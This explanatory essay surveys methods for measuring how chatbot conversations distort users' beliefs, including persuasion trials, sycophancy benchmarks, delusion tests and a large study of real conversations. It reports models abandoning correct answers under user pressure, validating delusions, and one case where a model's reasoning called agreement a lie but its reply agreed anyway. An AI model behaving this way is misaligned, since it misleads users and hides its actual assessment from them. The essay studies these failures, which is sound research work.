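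The study also scores belief change rather than accuracy. Someone who goes from 60 to 90 in the direction the model was pushing counts as having a strengthened belief, whether or not 90 is closer to the truth. The supplement task had no correct answer, because the researchers had invented both products. This design suits what Akbulut and colleagues were studying, which was whether a model can steer people. To measure epistemic harm with it, an evaluator would need to add statements with known answers and a group that reads balanced information.

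### Simulation for screening, people for calibration

Simulated listeners are still useful for deciding which conversations and models to examine more closely. In PUPPET, the best correlation between a simulator's predictions and real changes in belief was 0.46. At that correlation, if predictions and real changes are both normally distributed, the tenth of conversations with the highest predictions would contain about 30% of the tenth in which belief actually rose most. That is three times as many as random selection would find, though it still misses most of them.

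A developer could therefore score many conversations with several simulated listeners, such as a literal one, a credulous one and a suspicious one. The damp basement example shows why one listener is not enough. Conversations where the listeners disagree are good candidates for a human trial, because the harm there depends on which listener is most like a real user. The trial should also include a random sample of conversations that every listener rated as harmless, so that the developer can look for harms the simulation missed.

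The evaluator then uses the trial to calibrate the simulation. People have the same kinds of conversation and answer the same questions as the simulated listeners, and the evaluator compares the two sets of answers. The evaluator should compare the share who were badly misled as well as the average, since simulated listeners too rarely show large changes in belief. The evaluator should also check whether the simulated and human results rank several chatbots in the same order. If they don't, the developer shouldn't use the simulation to choose between models, let alone to train one.

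Simulation can reduce the number of participants needed, though not by much. If the evaluator uses simulated scores from a very large set of conversations to make an estimate from a small human sample more precise, a correlation of 0.46 reduces that number by at most about 21% ($0.46^2 \approx 0.21$). Calibration can also go out of date or fail for other populations. In the DeepMind study, 22 of the 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries showed a significant difference, so a simulated listener calibrated on Americans may be wrong about Indians. Simulated users may also change how the chatbot behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in simulated dialogues than in real ones.

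### Studies that may mislead their participants

Human trials raise an ethical problem, because measuring how much a chatbot misleads people requires letting it mislead some of them. Warning participants in detail would make them more suspicious than ordinary users and spoil the measurement.

The usual compromise is to withhold some information, limit the possible harm and explain everything afterwards. *The Hidden Puppet Master* avoided illegal and high-stakes topics such as self-harm, and told participants about the chatbot's hidden aim at the end. The DeepMind team had approval from an internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics. Its participants believed they could donate part of their payment to a civic organisation, but the organisation did not exist. Afterwards they watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it.

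Participants may understand the explanation well enough to pass a quiz and still hold the false belief. It would be safer to ask the belief questions again after the debriefing and offer more help to anyone whose answers are still less accurate than at the start. In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers came close to this by measuring belief again after correcting the model's false claims.

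Debriefing is harder when every claim was true, because there is no false claim to retract. Participants who learn only that the chatbot was biased in favour of an anxiety supplement still won't know what it left out, so the debriefing has to describe the three large trials and explain why they matter more than the six small ones. Researchers should also send it to people who quit halfway, since they may have been misled and wouldn't otherwise find out.

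Careful design can lower the risk further. Researchers can use invented products, because nobody can buy a supplement that doesn't exist, though participants also have no prior beliefs about it and can't have read about it elsewhere. Researchers can also compare the ordinary chatbot with an impartial version, which still measures the harm without making any chatbot more misleading.

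## Which existing multi-turn evaluations measure belief accuracy

Few evaluators can run a trial of this kind for every model, so most will look for a published benchmark. Most benchmarks test only for false statements. Shi and colleagues classified 50 benchmarks by the ways of misleading that each one tests. All 50 test fabrication, nine (18%) test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion, though not as their main focus. Those three are WOLF, which is based on the deception game Werewolf and has a category for misdirection; ELEPHANT, which tests whether a chatbot goes along with a user's framing of a situation; and PersuSafety, which covers unethical persuasion tactics.

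These counts depend on how each benchmark was coded, and another team might get somewhat different numbers. For example, Shi and colleagues include ELEPHANT among the 50 that test fabrication, but describe it as concerned with affirming a user's framing "rather than asserting direct falsehoods". A benchmark can also test for omission without measuring what anyone came to believe, so even the nine may not measure belief accuracy.

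### Seven things to check

An evaluation of conversation-level epistemic harm should meet seven conditions.

1. *Beliefs.* It measures what a listener believes, instead of grading what the chatbot wrote.
2. *Truth.* It scores those beliefs against the truth, or against what the evidence supports.
3. *Alternative.* It compares them with what the listener would have believed otherwise.
4. *Conversation.* It covers a whole conversation, in which each message can respond to the one before.
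5. *Listener.* The listeners are people, or a simulation that researchers have checked against people's beliefs.
6. *Tails.* It reports how many listeners ended up badly misled, as well as the average.
7. *Durability.* It measures beliefs again days or weeks later.

### Tests of whether a model holds its answer

The largest family of multi-turn tests measures sycophancy. A user repeatedly disagrees with a correct answer, and the evaluator records whether the model gives way. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, which has 500 prompts with five turns each, covering debates, stereotypes and questions based on a false assumption. It measures how many turns pass before the model changes its position and how often the position changes. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) also extended sycophancy testing to longer dialogues,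 using prompts that elicit four types of sycophantic bias.

One weakness of such benchmarks, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out, is that each fixes its own number of turns and wording for the disagreement. A newer test, *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), shows how much these choices matter. It replaces the script with a language model that plays a confidently mistaken user for up to 25 turns. In each turn, this model reads the chatbot's last reply, picks one of 24 tactics, such as an appeal to emotion or to what everybody knows, and writes a one-sentence challenge. A judge model then scores from 0 to 4 how firmly the chatbot still holds the correct position. A score of 0, called a "collapse", means the chatbot has asserted the user's false claim as a general truth.

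The table shows the percentage of 100 conversations that had collapsed by turn 5 and by turn 25. For questions with a false assumption, the figures include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model never gave the correct answer.

| Model | False assumption, 5 turns | False assumption, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
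| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

A five-turn test would have missed many of these failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed less often by turn five with SYCON-Bench's fixed messages (20% of conversations) than when the simulated user adapted to its replies (50%). Claude Sonnet 5 served as both the simulated user and the judge, which may have affected its own result. A human who labelled 100 turns agreed with its verdicts on 88% of them.

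These are serious failures, and a user who hears a chatbot finally agree that traffic lights weigh cars may well believe it. But the collapse rate depends on what the chatbot asserts, so, like a factuality score, it misses a chatbot that gives the right answer once and then mentions only true facts that favour the user's view. Tang and colleagues do record "soft caves", replies in which the position has weakened and the correct answer has disappeared, although the chatbot hasn't asserted the false one. This measure should catch some one-sided replies. They also give an example of a reply that passes the main test but still conveys the stereotype. It tells a traveller that they needn't believe everyone in a country is out to get them, but should act as if that were true.

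We can't use the simulated user to measure how a conversation affects beliefs either, because its instructions forbid it to concede, even to a persuasive answer. It will be just as wrong after an excellent conversation as after a terrible one, so it is useful only for putting pressure on the model.

A chatbot is also not always right to hold its position. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, criticise SYCON-Bench for failing to separate yielding to pressure from updating on good evidence. Their benchmark has 500 scenarios, each with five user messages and five replies. In their running example, a team lead believes a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The chatbot should keep saying that nobody has shown intent if the team lead just insists, but change its view if the team lead produces a message in which the colleague admits it.

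One rule nearly addresses the problem of selected facts. It requires the chatbot to apply comparable standards to evidence on both sides, so a chatbot fails if it treats the missed deadline as proof and dismisses records showing that the colleague was overloaded. On average, the eight models broke this rule in 18% of the sycophancy scenarios. But the judge reads only the transcript. The user mentioned the workload records, so the judge can see that the chatbot dismissed them. If the chatbot answers a question about an anxiety supplement and never mentions the three large trials, the judge can't learn from the transcript that they exist.

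The share of sycophancy conversations containing some failure ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate from 27.4% to 3.1%, but raised its failure rate from 0.9% to 15.5% in the scenarios that test how a model responds to a user's feelings. Pulipaka and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between honesty and warmth. But the instruction might also make some users' beliefs less accurate, even as it makes the answers more accurate, because people may ignore a correct answer from a chatbot that seems not to have listened to them. Testing this would require asking users what they believe after talking to the model with and without the instruction.

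### Tests of the model's own beliefs

Several benchmarks do measure beliefs over a conversation, but the beliefs are the model's. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven open-weight models evidence one piece at a time and compared their estimates with a correct reference. The simplest task uses a coin with an unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start and $n_h$ of the first $t$ flips are heads, the probability that the next flip is heads is

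$$\frac{1 + n_h}{2 + t}$$

After eight heads in ten flips, for instance, the right answer is 9/12, or 75%. The models usually adjusted their estimates in the right direction. Smaller models often adjusted too little, while larger ones frequently became too confident, moving towards 0% or 100% when the right answer was well short of either.

In another task, the models judged who was at fault in disputes from a Reddit forum. A model that took part in a simulated conversation with the person telling the story favoured that person more than one that only read the same evidence. Tests that give a model a finished transcript may therefore underestimate how biased it would be as a participant.

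Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to persuade six models of falsehoods and checked their beliefs after each message with a separate yes-or-no question that they left out of the conversation. For Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5% of the belief changes came after the first message. Asking models to state their confidence made them accept the falsehoods sooner. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, measured calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. After one persuasive message, the calibration error of Llama 3.1-8B grew by 10 to 20 percentage points on three sets of questions.

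The SPINE results suggest that a model with accurate beliefs can still give its users inaccurate ones. Four of the tested models produce a readable record of their reasoning. In 50% to 89% of the collapses that the researchers could examine, depending on the model and type of question, that record still contained the correct position when the chatbot gave way. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out.

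The methods are still useful. Evaluators could reverse the roles in the coin task, so that the chatbot sees all the flips and tells a person about some of them, and the person estimates the coin's bias. The evaluators would then know the actual bias, the estimate that all the flips support, and the person's estimate after hearing the chatbot's selection. Huang and colleagues asked about beliefs without keeping the question or answer in the conversation, which also works for simulated listeners but not for people, who remember the question.

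### Grading transcripts for delusion

Another group of tests grew out of reports of people who lost touch with reality while using a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant, started using one for office tasks in early 2025 and came to believe the world was a simulation. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, became convinced over three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory with it. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project has recorded almost 300 such cases.

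These cases are weak evidence about misleading people with true statements, because the chats also contained falsehoods. The chatbots confirmed the simulation and vouched for the mathematics, and a claim-level check could have flagged many of their statements. But the cases do show feedback between user and chatbot, which can't be seen in single answers.

Spiral-Bench, by the independent developer Sam Paech, was an early attempt to test for this. The language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, suggestible user for 20 turns, starting from one of 30 opening messages about subjects such as conspiracies, AI consciousness or a grand new theory. GPT-5 then grades every reply on nine behaviours, including good ones such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and bad ones such as reinforcing a delusion or raising the emotional stakes.

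Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), including Paech, repeated part of this test by hand in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. Research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into the ordinary ChatGPT website and graded the replies. The team also ran the same openings through the API, the programming interface that nearly all benchmarks use. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. But the API version of ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly as the website version, even though OpenAI provides that endpoint for evaluating the website's model. One endpoint's behaviour also reversed completely within two months.

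The two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41 from turn to turn, so the grading was less certain than the averages suggest. A bigger limitation for measuring belief accuracy is that nobody asks the simulated user what it believes at the end, so a chatbot gets credit for pushing back whether or not the pushback works.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses conversations with real users instead of a simulated one. The researchers took 589 excerpts from transcripts donated by eighteen people who had experienced delusions and other psychological harm while using chatbots. They give a model part of a conversation, ending with one of the user's messages, and have GPT-5.1 check the model's reply for one of 16 behaviours. The rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, was 86% in the original replies, 50% when GPT-4o answered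 again, and 16% for GPT-5.4.

The drop from 86% to 50% is mostly due to selection. The researchers chose excerpts because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. The effect of longer conversations is more informative. Including 100 more of the earlier messages before an excerpt raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after Moore and colleagues controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way.

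DelusionEval never feeds a model's reply back into the conversation. The next excerpt continues with what the original chatbot said, so even if a model's third reply might have talked the user down, the fourth message still comes from someone whom the original chatbot has been encouraging. The test therefore measures how a model behaves when it joins a spiral already under way, but can't measure whether the model would have started one.

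### Counting distorted beliefs in real use

None of these tests can measure how often users end up with false beliefs in practice. The best available estimate comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic staff. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, without reading them directly. The models rated "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs, as severe in 0.076% of conversations, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 severe cases.

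Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or ending a relationship because of it. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, because most people who come to believe something false don't announce it in the chat.

In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the most common problem was Claude validating what the user already believed. The second most common was Claude giving precise answers to questions nobody could answer. Outright fabrication was rare. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling. Factuality benchmarks can't test many of these claims, because a fact-checker can't look up whether a user's colleague is plotting against them.

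Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, even those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Developers therefore can't use satisfaction as a substitute for accuracy, and training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how the conversations affected people's beliefs. Someone who arrives convinced that the neighbours are spying on them may leave equally convinced, or might have found more encouragement on an internet forum. The classifier also had to use the transcript alone to judge what was true. The method covers only one conversation at a time, so it misses beliefs that build up over weeks.

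It does give a rough count of real conversations in which something goes wrong, which is part of what the persuasion experiments lacked. But the count leaves out conversations that look normal. If someone asked about the supplement, received ten accurate sentences about favourable trials and said thank you, the classifier would probably not have flagged the conversation.

### What developers report

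Anthropic's stated standard for honesty covers that conversation. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's definition includes not creating false impressions "through framing, omission, or technically-true-but-misleading statements". Anthropic's automated audit of transcripts covers important omissions, sycophancy, deceiving users and encouraging delusions, which is a broader list than most benchmarks have.

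The multi-turn results that developers report are mostly about safety. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing of areas such as usage policy and user wellbeing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in serious cases where the danger "emerges from the broader context rather than an explicit request". Testing the broader context is better than testing one message at a time. But asking whether a supplement works isn't a dangerous request in any context, so a model can handle every dangerous request well and still leave the person who asked misinformed.

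### The evaluations compared

The table applies the seven conditions to these evaluations and to the main ones discussed earlier. Where an evaluation doesn't measure a listener's beliefs, the "truth" column shows whether it scores what it does measure against the truth. "Partly" covers cases such as a simulated listener that researchers have checked only against ratings of deceptiveness, or a test that grades single replies within a longer conversation.

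| Evaluation | Beliefs | Truth | Alternative | Conversation | Listener | Tails | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| KnowMT-Bench | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| SYCON-Bench, TRUTH DECAY | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| SPINE | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| FIGS | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
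| BayesBench | Model's own | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Spiral-Bench | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| DelusionEval | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Study of Claude use | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Belief misalignment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| PUPPET | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepMind manipulation study | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
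| DeliberationBench | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Eight-week persuasion trial | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conspiracy experiments (2026) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Medical advice trial | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Number puzzle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Political knowledge trial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

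Most of the automated benchmarks, which developers can run on every new model, are in the upper half of the table and don't measure a listener's beliefs. The human studies measure beliefs, but several have no correct answer to score them against. Belief misalignment is the only automated measure here that scores a listener's beliefs against the truth, but its listener is simulated.

The number puzzle by Batista and Griffiths comes out ahead on a simple count, but it concerns an arbitrary rule about even numbers. Among studies of questions people really ask, the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, which compared chatbots with search engines on political topics, comes closest. The medical trial comes nearly as close and has higher stakes, but it recorded only people's final answers, so it can't show how confident they were or whether the chatbot changed their minds.

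The political trial's researchers might be able to fill some of its gaps without new participants. They could count how many people in each group became clearly less accurate. The seven-point scale would make the count rough, but the count would show whether chatbots and search misled different numbers of users despite their similar averages.

The rest needs a new trial in which participants give their answers as probabilities, each topic includes a statement of the overall conclusion, and a third group uses an impartial version of the same chatbot. Some topics would have plenty of true evidence on both sides. All participants would answer the questions again a month later.

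Such a trial would have to be larger than the original, which had 1,147 participants. Suppose that 10% of chatbot users and 6% of search users end up badly misled. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 720 people per group, or 2,160 for three groups. If a fifth of them don't return after a month, the evaluator has to recruit 2,700. Detecting a difference between 4% and 2% would require about 1,140 people per group at the final survey.

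A large developer could afford such a trial once or twice a year, but not for every release. Between trials, the quickest improvement would be to take a benchmark that already has the conversations and add a listener whose beliefs can be measured. FIGS, for example, could let its simulated user change its mind and have it rate a few statements before and after each conversation. People could then rate the same statements in a sample of the scenarios to check the simulated ratings.
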